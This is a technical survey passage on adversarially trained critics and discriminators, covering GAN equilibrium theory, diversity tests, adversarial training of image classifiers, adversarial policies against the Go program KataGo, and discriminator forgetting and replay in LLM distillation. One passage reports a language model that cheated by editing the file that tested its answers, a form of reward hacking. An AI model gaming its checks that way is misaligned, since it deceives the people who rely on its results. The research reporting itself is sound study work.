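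A saved discriminator's gap can't exceed the distance, because the distance is the largest gap that any discriminator in the class can produce. A wide gap on fresh outputs is therefore good evidence that an unseen policy differs from the reference, though not necessarily that it is worse. A narrow gap is only weak evidence that the two are alike, since another discriminator in the class might produce a wider one.

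A policy can match the reference's average score on one saved discriminator by memorizing far fewer outputs than it would need to match it on the whole class. For a single discriminator, the first step of the proof is enough, so p drops out. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a policy memorizes 300 random reference outputs that weren't used to train the discriminator, its average score will be within 0.1 of the reference's with a probability above 99%, however large the discriminator is. For the whole class of million-parameter discriminators, the corollary requires about a hundred million outputs. Only a developer who fits a new discriminator to each policy can apply this stricter test.

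The theorem does imply that the saved discriminator's average score on a large sample from an unseen policy will be close to its true average for that policy. But the theorem doesn't establish what that average will be, or whether the discriminator ranks the policy's outputs correctly.

### Counting duplicate faces

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to test whether trained generators have so little variety. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. More generally, duplicates become likely in a sample of about √N draws from N equally likely outcomes. They draw s images from a generator, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks those for near-duplicates. If samples of size s contain a duplicate at least half the time, the generator probably has no more than about s² distinct images.

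Arora and Zhang first tested generators trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a standard image GAN, a sample of about 400 generated faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate, and a sample of 640 had a 90% chance. This suggests that DCGAN can generate at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to the generator's random input, needed about 1,000 faces for an even chance of a duplicate, which suggests about a million distinct faces. That is about five times the size of the training set, but Arora and Zhang consider it far below the real variety of human faces. Arora, Risteski and Zhang prove in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that ALI's training objective can't rule out a severe loss of variety either.

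Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 6,000 in each of ten classes, varied widely by class. The generator was a Stacked GAN, the best available for this dataset at the time. Samples of 50 were enough to find duplicates among cars and frogs, which suggests the generator could produce about 2,500 distinct images of each. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships needed samples of 500, or about 250,000 distinct images each. The duplicates looked quite different from the nearest training images, so the generator had not simply copied its data.

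Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator, leaving the other settings unchanged. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. One would expect this pattern if training exploited the blind spot described in Corollary 3.2. But Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude, and a larger discriminator may also help the generator in other ways.

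The birthday calculation behind these estimates assumes that all images are equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise drew from an enormous variety, a sample of 20 would have about a 61% chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang accept this but regard such concentration as a failure in itself. They treat their figures as upper bounds because duplicates that the program misses make a generator look more varied than it is. The test also needs sharp images, so it was inconclusive for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator whose faces were too blurry to compare.

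### What more capacity buys and what it costs

A larger discriminator can expose less varied policies, but *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that it can also generalize less well. The paper starts with very small discriminators, each a single neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. If every such neuron has the same average on two distributions, so does every weighted sum of these neurons. Those sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of policy outputs, so the two distributions must be identical.

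This doesn't contradict Corollary 3.2, because a memorized sample is at a small distance from the reference but not at zero. A small distance can still allow a large difference on some tests. Suppose a test is a weighted sum of discriminators in the class, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1,000. With a neural net distance of 0.001, the two distributions can still differ by as much as 1 on that test. A larger class can express the same test with smaller weights, so the same distance allows a smaller difference.

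When the discriminator is a single neuron, the guarantee is very weak in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues compare the neural net distance with the bounded Lipschitz distance, a relative of the Wasserstein distance that can't exceed 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounded Lipschitz distance in n dimensions is at most the neural net distance raised to the power 2/(n + 3). With n = 100, a neural net distance of 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.87, which excludes very little. A bound of 0.1 would require a neural net distance below 10⁻⁵¹.

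A stronger distance requires more data. Zhang and colleagues bound the sampling error by the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class, which measures how well the discriminators can fit random labels. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the generator. When the discriminators are single neurons, four times as many examples halve the bound. When they measure the same result by the bounded Lipschitz distance, halving the bound in 100 dimensions takes about 10³¹ times as many examples.

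If a class of discriminators can tell the reference apart from a policy that has memorized m random reference outputs, it can also overfit a training set of m examples. The training set is itself a random sample from the reference, so the class can tell the two apart as well. Some discriminators in the class therefore score the training examples quite differently from fresh reference outputs, and training may select one of them. To detect a policy that has memorized more outputs without this overfitting, a developer needs both a larger discriminator and more reference examples.

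### Discriminators matched to a generator

One way around the conflict is to require less of the discriminator. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) observe in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that it only has to separate the reference from distributions the generator can produce, not from every conceivable distribution.

Bai and colleagues study generators that are invertible networks, in which each output comes from exactly one random input. The ideal score is the logarithm of a probability ratio, and a network can compute the probability of an output by running the generator backwards. A discriminator with one or two more layers than the generator can therefore represent the ideal score for any pair of generators in the family. Bai and colleagues prove that the squared Wasserstein distance is then at most the neural net distance times a constant that depends on the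 family. A small enough neural net distance therefore rules out a serious loss of variety.

The memorized sample is not a counterexample, because an invertible network cannot concentrate its outputs on a finite set of points. Bai and colleagues also limit the size of the weights and of their inverses, which prevents the generator from getting arbitrarily close to such a concentration. They extend the result, with a modified distance and weaker bounds, to generators whose outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which is more realistic for images.

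The guarantee needs only polynomially many examples, but the bound on the sampling error becomes informative only with more than roughly n⁴ of them, or about 10¹⁴ for a 32-by-32 colour image. The theory also assumes that the generator family can produce the reference exactly.

Bai and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary discriminators may do better than the theory guarantees, at least on simple data. They trained small GANs to reproduce a circle and a spiral in two dimensions, where the Wasserstein distance is easy to measure. At intervals, they trained a separate discriminator from scratch on fresh samples to estimate the neural net distance. The two distances rose and fell together. They conjecture that GANs lose variety because training fails to minimize the distance, rather than because discriminators are too weak. Experiments on two-dimensional curves can't show whether this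 is true for images, and Arora and Zhang's results with larger discriminators suggest the opposite.

A matched design is of limited help to a developer with a saved discriminator. Its guarantee covers independently trained generators from the same family, but only if the developer fits a new discriminator to each one. The guarantee doesn't cover generators from outside the family.

### Differences that no practical discriminator finds

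For some generators, no practical increase in a discriminator's capacity is enough to detect that their output differs from the reference distribution. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that small, shallow networks can generate such output for many reference distributions. The output is far from the reference in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator of polynomial size can tell the two apart. The proof builds on the pseudorandom generator, a cryptographic tool that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random to any efficient test.

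In a demonstration, Chen and colleagues used a generator that stretched 50 random bits into 200, so it could produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. Networks with one to four hidden layers still failed to distinguish its output from truly random strings. The researchers think ordinary training is quite unlikely to produce such a generator. They also note that if no efficient algorithm can tell the difference, it shouldn't matter for any practical use of the outputs.

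Without adversarial training, language models can learn to produce text that small discriminators can't distinguish from the training text. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that read a text up to some point, plus the next k tokens, and answer yes or no. Suppose a test's rate of yes answers differs by α between real and generated continuations. Shifting the model's probabilities away from the continuations that the test flags then lowers the model's average prediction loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. If a slightly larger model can't achieve that reduction, no such test exists within the size limit.

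Passing larger tests requires a larger model, and the proof assumes recurrent networks that reach the lowest possible loss for their size. Under these conditions, any small enough saved discriminator with yes-or-no outputs will give the model's text and the real text nearly the same average score, whichever policy it was trained with.

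## What the end of adversarial training certifies

Ideally, co-training ends at an equilibrium, where neither side can improve. The policy can't get a better score from this critic, and no other critic would better separate the policy from the reference. At equilibrium, the critic is guaranteed not to score any other policy higher than the trained one, even policies it never trained with. But this guarantee isn't useful if some policy can imitate the reference, and actual training may never reach an equilibrium.

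### The minimax guarantee

Arora and colleagues treat co-training as a game with the payoff

F(policy, D) = average of φ(D(x)) over the reference + average of φ(1 − D(x)) over the policy's outputs.

Training the critic D raises this payoff, and training the policy lowers it. A critic that always outputs 1/2 gets 2φ(1/2), the payoff for guessing. (The neural net distance is the highest payoff that any critic in the class can get, minus 2φ(1/2).)

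In many games, a player does best by choosing at random. Someone who always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors loses to scissors, but someone who plays each option a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to the game between policy and critic. There is a mixture of policies, a mixture of critics and a number V, the value of the game, such that:

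- no critic in the class gets more than V on average against the mixture of policies;
- no policy in the class keeps the average payoff of the mixture of critics below V.

The second line guarantees a result for every policy in the class, whether or not it took part in training. With φ(t) = t, the payoff is 1 plus the reference's average score minus the policy's average score, so the reference outscores every policy in the class by at least V − 1 on average.

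A developer can turn the mixture of critics into one scoring rule by averaging their scores. Because φ is concave, the averaged score does at least as well as a random choice among the critics. The last critic of a training run doesn't have this guarantee by itself.

"Every policy in the class" means every setting of the parameters in one network design. Next year's larger model is probably outside the class, so even a strong guarantee might not cover it.

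### Why the guarantee is empty when the policy can win

Theorem 4.2 of Arora and colleagues gives the value of the game when the policies are flexible enough. They assume that for any possible output, some policy in the class produces almost exactly that output every time. The value then follows from two bounds:

1. The critic can always output 1/2, which gets 2φ(1/2) whatever the policy does. V is therefore at least 2φ(1/2).
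2. The policy side can draw a reference output at random and use the policy that reproduces it. The resulting mixture is almost identical to the reference. If the critics give nearly identical outputs nearly identical scores, their payoff is at most about the average of φ(D(x)) + φ(1 − D(x)) over the reference. That is never more than 2φ(1/2), because φ is concave. V is therefore at most 2φ(1/2).

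The value of the game is exactly that of guessing, and a critic that always outputs 1/2 attains it. With φ(t) = t, the guaranteed gap between the reference and any policy is zero. This constant critic satisfies the guarantee for every policy in the class, but it can't tell a good output from a bad one.

For critics with p parameters, a mixture of roughly p/ε² policies comes within ε of this equilibrium, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Arora and colleagues also show how to combine the mixture into a single network with one more layer and on the order of p² parameters. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) likewise shows, for several kinds of GAN, that a generator that reproduces the reference is at equilibrium with a constant discriminator.

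A critic cannot both give informative scores and guarantee that no policy beats the reference's average score. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, a policy that always output A beat that average. Whenever the scores are unequal, a policy can beat the average by always producing the highest-scoring output, so the guarantee holds only if the critic gives all three outputs the same score.

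Equilibrium critics can still differ on outputs that the reference never produces. One critic might give 1/2 to every output, while another gives 1/2 to everything the reference can produce and 0 to everything else. Both have the guarantee, but only the second would make a good filter for nonsense. A developer who knows only that a critic is at equilibrium can't tell which of the two it is.

### When the guarantee has content

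The value exceeds that of guessing only if no mixture of policies in the class can fool all the critics. In an example that Farnia and Ozdaglar analyse, the reference produces normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Each policy also produces normally distributed numbers, with any mean and a standard deviation of at least 1. The critic's score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance, as in a Wasserstein GAN.

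The score −|x|, which is highest at zero, averages −0.40 on the reference. Every policy's outputs are too spread out to average more than −0.80. The critic's average score is therefore at least 0.40 higher on the reference than on any policy in the class, including those it wasn't trained against. This guarantee concerns averages, so it doesn't establish that the critic ranks individual outputs correctly.

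The result is less favourable when no single policy can match the reference, as when the reference has standard deviation 2 and the policies can have at most 1. The best critic against the closest policy is |x|, which averages 1.60 on the reference and 0.80 on the policy. But if that critic is frozen, a policy can raise its average score to about 10 by moving its mean to 10. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no single policy and single critic are in equilibrium here. Mixing policies doesn't produce a useful critic either. If the policy's mean is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation √3, the combined outputs match the reference exactly, so the critic can do no better than guessing.

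For a learned imitator, then, the guarantee is informative only when imitation is bound to fail, and the developer is trying to avoid that failure. Tasks with right and wrong answers are more promising, because a critic might reject every wrong answer even when the policy is very capable. Prover-verifier games are designed to train such a critic.

### What gradient training does instead

In ordinary co-training, the critic trains on one sequence of policies, each slightly different from the last. The procedure never searches the whole class of policies for the one that this critic judges least accurately.

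Arora and colleagues caution that even when an equilibrium exists, backpropagation, the usual training method, may not find it easily. According to *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018), finding an equilibrium between a single policy and a single critic is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Alternating gradient updates are only guaranteed to find a stationary point, where the gradients are zero. Such a point may not be an equilibrium, even if only small changes to the policy or critic are considered.

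Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether trained GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three standard designs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the payoff any further. In all six experiments, the payoff fell rapidly from the start and the images lost their quality completely. The discriminators had worked well while training alongside their generators, but once frozen they could not guide even those same generators.

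A more general test uses the duality gap, which Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, propose as a measure of progress:

gap = (highest payoff of any critic against this policy) − (lowest payoff that any policy can force on this critic).

The gap is zero only at equilibrium. Its second term matters most for reusing the critic, because it measures the critic against the worst policy it could face. Grnarova and colleagues estimate each term by training a copy of the current opponent for a fixed number of steps, then measuring the result on separate data. In one run, a generator of handwritten digits ended up producing only one digit. The estimated gap was flat but well above zero, so the run was stable but not at equilibrium.

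The estimate can miss bad policies. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing the exact gap is NP-hard. A short search that starts from the partner probably covers mostly policies that resemble it. Research on image classifiers and Go programs shows that a more thorough search can find failures that a weaker one misses.

### Image classifiers that resist one attack

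An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training adds such images, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. The classifier corresponds to the critic, and the attack to the policy.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, after adversarial training with a cheap attack that computes its alteration in one step. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 on several attacks, all with the same limit on how much each pixel could change:

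| Attack | Error of the ordinary classifier | Error after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The one-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| A slight variant of that attack | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| The worst of 20 attacks prepared on other classifiers | 51.2% | 40.8% |

Judged by the attack it trained on, the classifier had become almost immune. The variant shows that most of this protection was an illusion.

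The attack uses the classifier's own gradient to find a harmful alteration. Training can therefore reduce the error either by making the classifier robust or by making its gradient less useful to the attack, which then produces weak images. Tramèr and colleagues found evidence of the second. A different, undefended classifier had an error rate of 31.1% on images prepared using the adversarially trained classifier, compared with 39.2% on images prepared using the ordinary Inception v3. They liken this to reward hacking. In co-training generally, a partner may fail to fool its critic because the critic is strong or because co-training has left the partner weak.

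To remedy this, they took some of the altered images from other, fixed classifiers, whose attacks the training could not weaken. This cut the error on the worst attack from other classifiers from 40.8% to 33.4%, but raised the error on unaltered images to 24.2%. They also prove that the protection extends to a future attack if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. A 2017 competition showed how much that condition matters. The winning defence had the best average accuracy, 95.3%, but only 11.8% accuracy on some of the submitted attacks.

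Later work used stronger training attacks, but the protection remained specific to the kind of alteration. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a classifier of small photographs against tiny changes to every pixel. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also choose larger changes to fewer pixels, and to 8.7% when the second option was a small rotation and shift instead. Training on both kinds of alteration in each case raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. But the 65.7% fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined tiny pixel changes with rotations and shifts rather than choosing between them.

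More training can't always solve this. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a two-class task from earlier research, with one strong clue and many weak ones. An attacker can overwrite the strong clue by changing one input feature a lot, or all the weak clues by changing every feature a little. They prove that no classifier does better than guessing on average over the two attacks. The best possible guarantee against both attacks is therefore worthless, as in the game with a flexible policy, though a good guarantee against either attack alone may exist.

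*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It scored accuracy as a percentage of that achieved by a classifier trained on the particular attack. The best defence averaged 68% over all attacks, but on its worst attack no defence exceeded 3.3%, and all 16 did worse than random guessing. When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) gave attacks up to 500 steps instead of 10, two earlier defences also lost accuracy sharply, while the paper's own method held up better.

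The language-model evidence is more encouraging. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the success rates of three outside attack methods also fell, from 45–62% to 7–25%, after a model was trained jointly with an attacker.

### Go programs and unfamiliar opponents

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learns by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves. Another part, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from the current position and learns from the results of the same games. Idealized versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, so one might expect a program this strong to be close to it.

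In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze the Go program KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, solely to beat it. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move and played well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

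The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. For most of such a game, the value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

A value function predicts results for particular players, so part of the error could arise because KataGo's was trained to predict games against itself, in which KataGo might not have exploited the ring. The larger cause is probably that self-play had seldom produced positions of this kind, since the network could learn about them from self-play once they were included. When KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from such positions, the program learned to defend against the original adversary, which then won none of 50 games against one updated version.

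The repair did not last. After further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games, again by capturing a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three more thorough defences:

- **More training on known positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples. New adversaries still won 91% of games against the network from the end of 2023, using an unrelated trick, and 56% against the May 2024 network even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
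- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. A separately trained adversary nevertheless won 81% of games with less than 5% of its computing power.
- **A different network design.** They trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It lost 78% of games to an adversary that used another version of the ring.

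The second defence is the closest to co-training a critic with a policy. Its success against all earlier adversaries was little evidence of how it would do against the next one. The ring attacks differed from round to round in ways a human player would find minor.

The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary won 81% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little computing power. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

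Despite these failures, the value network is still useful against ordinary opponents. KataGo beats the best human players, which it could hardly do if its estimates were poor in normal games. The failures appeared when someone trained an opponent against the frozen network.

### Three statements and the evidence for each

A successful adversarial run ends with a policy that the current critic can hardly tell from the reference. This shows less than it may seem to. The statements below differ in what stays fixed and what someone has to search through. The last one can be proved in narrow cases. Tramèr and Boneh mention certified defences, which have a proven minimum accuracy against one kind of alteration, but that minimum is much lower than the accuracy adversarial training achieves in tests.

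| Statement | In terms of the payoff | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fools this critic | F(policy, critic) is no better than guessing | The saved critic's scores on fresh outputs from the policy and the reference. A few hundred of each give a rough answer. |
| The policy fools every critic in the class | F(policy, D) is no better than guessing for any D in the class | New critics, trained against the frozen policy and tested on fresh outputs. One that separates the policy from the reference refutes the statement. If none does, training may still have missed a better critic. |
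| This critic catches every policy in the class | F(π, critic) is clearly better than guessing for every policy π in the class | A proof, or a long search in which new policies train against the frozen critic from different starting points and with different methods. One that fools the critic refutes the statement. A failed search supports it only as far as the search was thorough. |

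## Memorizing samples and forgetting earlier policies

Even a discriminator with ample capacity can finish training with scores that mean little for other policies, because it can memorize its finite training sample. It can also forget how to recognize outputs that the partner policy has stopped producing, since its training data change as the partner does. A developer can detect memorization with fresh outputs from the reference and the current partner, but needs outputs from the partner's old checkpoints to detect forgetting.

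### When a discriminator memorizes its examples

Thanh-Tung and colleagues use the term "empirical discriminator" for one that trains on a finite dataset. Generated images and other continuous outputs practically never match a reference example exactly, so the best empirical discriminator gives every reference example a 1 and every generated example a 0. Its scores on the training data therefore don't depend on how good the partner is. They would be the same even if the partner matched the reference distribution perfectly, in which case the ideal discriminator would give every example 1/2.

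Ordinary networks are large enough for this. Thanh-Tung and colleagues construct a network with one hidden layer that separates the two sets using about one parameter for every number in the dataset. For 50,000 small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, and as many generated images, the network would have about 307 million parameters. Deeper networks may need far fewer. The sampling theorem of Arora and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires more examples than parameters.

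The problem gets worse as the generator improves. An excellent generated image is still labeled "generated", so a discriminator that fits every label has to reject the image because of accidental details. In a small test, Thanh-Tung and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate samples from two normal distributions. It overfitted a small sample, and even with a sample large enough to characterize both distributions, its scores were very different from the ideal scores.

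A developer can detect memorization by checking whether the discriminator does much better on its training examples than on examples kept out of training. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021), which uses saved discriminators to correct an image-segmentation model's mistakes, describes two discriminators with the same total loss on held-out data. One had memorized its real training images. On held-out data, it still classified generated images correctly but labeled real ones as fake. The other gave every image the same middling score. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to look at the losses on real and generated images separately.

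Testing a discriminator only on an unseen policy's outputs would not reveal that it rejects everything new. Such a discriminator would correctly flag all of those outputs, and so appear to generalize perfectly. The test also needs fresh reference outputs, to show that the discriminator rejects good outputs too.

### What gradient penalties do

A discriminator's gradient measures how fast its score changes as an output changes slightly. Suppose a reference example and a generated one are a distance r apart, and their scores differ by ε. Between them, the score has to change at an average rate of ε/r. As the generator improves, r shrinks, so the discriminator needs a steeper gradient to keep the scores ε apart.

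Thanh-Tung and colleagues discourage this with a zero-centred gradient penalty. Training subtracts from the discriminator's objective

λ × average of ‖∇D(αx + (1 − α)y)‖²,

where x is a reference example, y is a generated one, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore applies at random points on the line between the two. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so separating the pair by ε costs at least λε²/r². With λ = 10 and ε = 0.5, this minimum is 0.025 for examples 10 apart but 250 for examples 0.1 apart. The discriminator can still separate outputs that clearly differ, but not near-duplicates. If λ is too large, it ends up giving everything the same score.

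Two other common penalties do less against memorization. One pushes the size of the gradient towards 1 instead of 0, which still allows a large difference in score between distant examples, and in high dimensions most examples are distant. The other penalizes the gradient only at the training examples, so a discriminator can still memorize them without penalty if its scores are flat around each one and change abruptly in between. In the test with two normal distributions, the penalty at the examples alone didn't help, and the penalty centred on 1 helped somewhat. The zero-centred penalty along the line brought the scores closest to the ideal.

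Thanh-Tung and colleagues also trained GANs on handwritten digits with five discriminator updates for each generator update, which encourages overfitting. With their penalty, the generator produced recognizable digits after 1,000 iterations. Without it, or with the other penalties, the generator had learned nothing after 10,000.

The penalty's effect depends on its strength, λ. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, used the same penalty on digits and found that the discriminator still overfitted at λ = 10. Its scores peaked sharply at the real training images and fell to nearly zero close by. At λ = 100, the peaks were much wider.

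Penalties applied only at the examples are still used, partly because they help training converge. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), for example, uses one called R1 to train a discriminator for an image generator. Text is harder to regularize this way because there is no continuous path from one sentence to another.

No penalty changes which policy the discriminator compares with the reference. A smooth, well-regularized discriminator may accurately score new outputs from the policy it was trained alongside and still give misleading scores to a policy that tends to produce different outputs.

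### Why discriminators forget

When a neural network learns a new task, the updates can overwrite what it needed for an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they call the study of learning from a sequence of tasks continual learning. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that GAN training is a continual learning problem even when the reference never changes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same view in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*. At each step, the discriminator has to separate the reference from the generator's current outputs. Those outputs keep changing, so the discriminator faces a long series of slightly different tasks, and ordinary training supplies examples only for the latest.

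Thanh-Tung and Tran identify two conditions for forgetting: training no longer uses information from the old tasks, and what the network learns for the new task doesn't help with the old ones. A toy experiment by Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, illustrates both. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to tell one class from all the others. The target switched to the next class every 1,000 iterations and returned to the first at iteration 10,000. At every switch, accuracy fell almost to 0.5, which is chance. It also dropped substantially on the return to the first class, though the classifier had already learned that task.

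They then repeated the experiment with an extra task that never changed, in which the network had to predict whether an image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Accuracy now kept improving from one class to the next and no longer fell to 0.5 at the switches. The constant task apparently made the network learn features useful for every class. The switches in this experiment are abrupt, whereas a policy usually changes gradually, so a real discriminator may forget more slowly.

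Liang and colleagues tested forgetting on the outputs of an actual generator. While a GAN trained on handwritten digits, they collected 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They trained a new discriminator to convergence on each set in turn and tested it on the earlier sets. After training on one more set, it was much worse at recognizing images from the previous one. Training to convergence on each set is a harsher test than the small updates of normal co-training, but the result shows that a discriminator that recognizes a generator's latest outputs may not recognize slightly older ones.

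Forgetting also occurs within normal co-training. Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the scores of fixed generated digits from iteration 10,000 to iteration 200,000. The ordinary discriminator's scores for the same old image varied seemingly at random. With the zero-centred penalty, the scores stayed below 0.5. They explain that the penalty creates a broad peak in the score around each real image. Such a discriminator can reject many kinds of bad output for the same reason, so training on the newest ones doesn't erase its ability to reject the others.

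The amount of forgetting depends on the network and the data. In the same paper, convolutional networks forgot less than simpler ones on celebrity faces, but on CIFAR-10 they still failed to tell real images from noisy versions.

### How old faults return

If the discriminator no longer penalizes an old fault, the policy can return to it. Both groups show this with reference data that form eight clusters on a circle. The generator first produces outputs in only one area. The discriminator learns to score that area low, and the generator moves to another. In the run by Liang and colleagues, the generator eventually returned to its first cluster. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's run, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified the generator's outputs from iteration 3,000 as real.

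Thanh-Tung and Tran give an even simpler example, in which the reference produces only the number 0 and the policy produces a single number that training can change. When the policy produces 1, the small discriminator in their experiment best separates 0 from 1 with a score that falls steadily as the number increases, so it scores −1 higher than 0, even though 0 is the only correct output. If the discriminator were frozen at this point, training would move the policy past 0 and on towards minus infinity. In co-training, the discriminator reverses its slope once the policy has passed 0, and the policy swings back and forth.

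Thanh-Tung and Tran then kept one old output from the other side of 0 in the training data. The discriminator now had to give low scores to outputs on both sides, and by iteration 10 its score peaked at 0. A policy trained against this discriminator would settle at 0 even if the discriminator were frozen. One old output was thus enough to make the critic reusable, but only in a one-dimensional setting, where outputs can be wrong in just two directions.

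Language models can go through part of this cycle. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems where it could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Its reward combined the test result with the score of a discriminator that compared its answers with demonstrations. Cheating rose around step 30 and soon fell to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to recognize it as typical of the model. A discriminator trained only on current outputs will get very few new examples of a fault after the policy stops committing it.

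### Protecting old knowledge without old outputs

Liang and colleagues reduced forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to parameters that mattered earlier. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

(λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ is a parameter's current value, wᵢ* is its earlier value, and Fᵢ estimates its importance to the earlier task. Liang and colleagues keep running totals so they don't need to store every earlier discriminator. They also gradually discount the oldest discriminators, because early ones are poor.

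On the eight clusters, this raised a score for the quality and variety of the generator's outputs from 2.8 to 7.7, averaged over ten runs, compared with about 7.9 for real data. Keeping all parameters near their running average gave 7.3, so most of the benefit didn't require knowing which parameters were important. In the test on successive sets of digits, the discriminator still forgot, but less severely.

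Chen and colleagues added their rotation task to full-sized GANs. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 56.7 to 47.6. On celebrity faces it rose from 23.8 to 26.1, perhaps because the orientation of a face is too easy to recognize. These figures measure the generator's performance, so they don't show that the final discriminator judges old outputs better.

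### Replay in persistent-negative distillation

Replay keeps outputs of earlier policies in the critic's training data. Liang and colleagues describe a 2017 image method that filled half of each discriminator batch with old generated images, on the grounds that a generated image should always count as fake. They object that this requires storage and halves the number of current images in each batch.

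Ma and colleagues use replay in a method they call persistent-negative adversarial distillation. It adds a pool of earlier comparisons to the co-training loop of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, in which a student model imitates GPT-5-Chat. One round works as follows:

1. The student writes eight new responses to each prompt.
2. Each new response forms a comparison with GPT-5-Chat's response to the same prompt.
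3. The discriminator trains on a batch of 256 comparisons. A fraction ρ comes from a pool of earlier comparisons and the rest are new. While the pool is still filling up, new comparisons take the remaining places.
4. The updated discriminator scores only the new responses, and the student trains on those scores.
5. The new comparisons enter the pool, which keeps the most recent 4,096.

Old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training. If π is the student's current distribution of responses and h is the distribution in the pool, the negative distribution is

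q = (1 − ρ)π + ρh.

In Ma and colleagues' earlier example, the teacher's probabilities for responses A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, the current student's are 0.2 and 0.8, and the pool contains both equally often. With ρ = 0.5, the mixture contains A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65, so A's reward lead over B falls from 2.77 to log[(0.8/0.35)/(0.2/0.65)] = 2.01. A still ranks above B, but the reward is less sensitive to the student's latest change.

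The same formula shows how replay preserves the penalty on an old fault. Suppose the teacher gives a false answer 1% of the time and a correct one 99% of the time. An earlier student gave each half the time, but the current student matches the teacher. Without replay, the ideal discriminator scores the two answers equally. If half the negatives come from the earlier student, the false answer makes up 25.5% of all negatives and scores about 3.5 below the correct one.

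Replay can also bias the reward. In the example of responses A and B, the student may have reached the teacher's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the pool still contains the two equally often. A then scores 0.77 above B, so the reward pushes the student to produce A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that replay reduces the error in the reward only if it lowers the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. A pool of recent responses limits the bias because they resemble current ones, but it retains little from much earlier policies.

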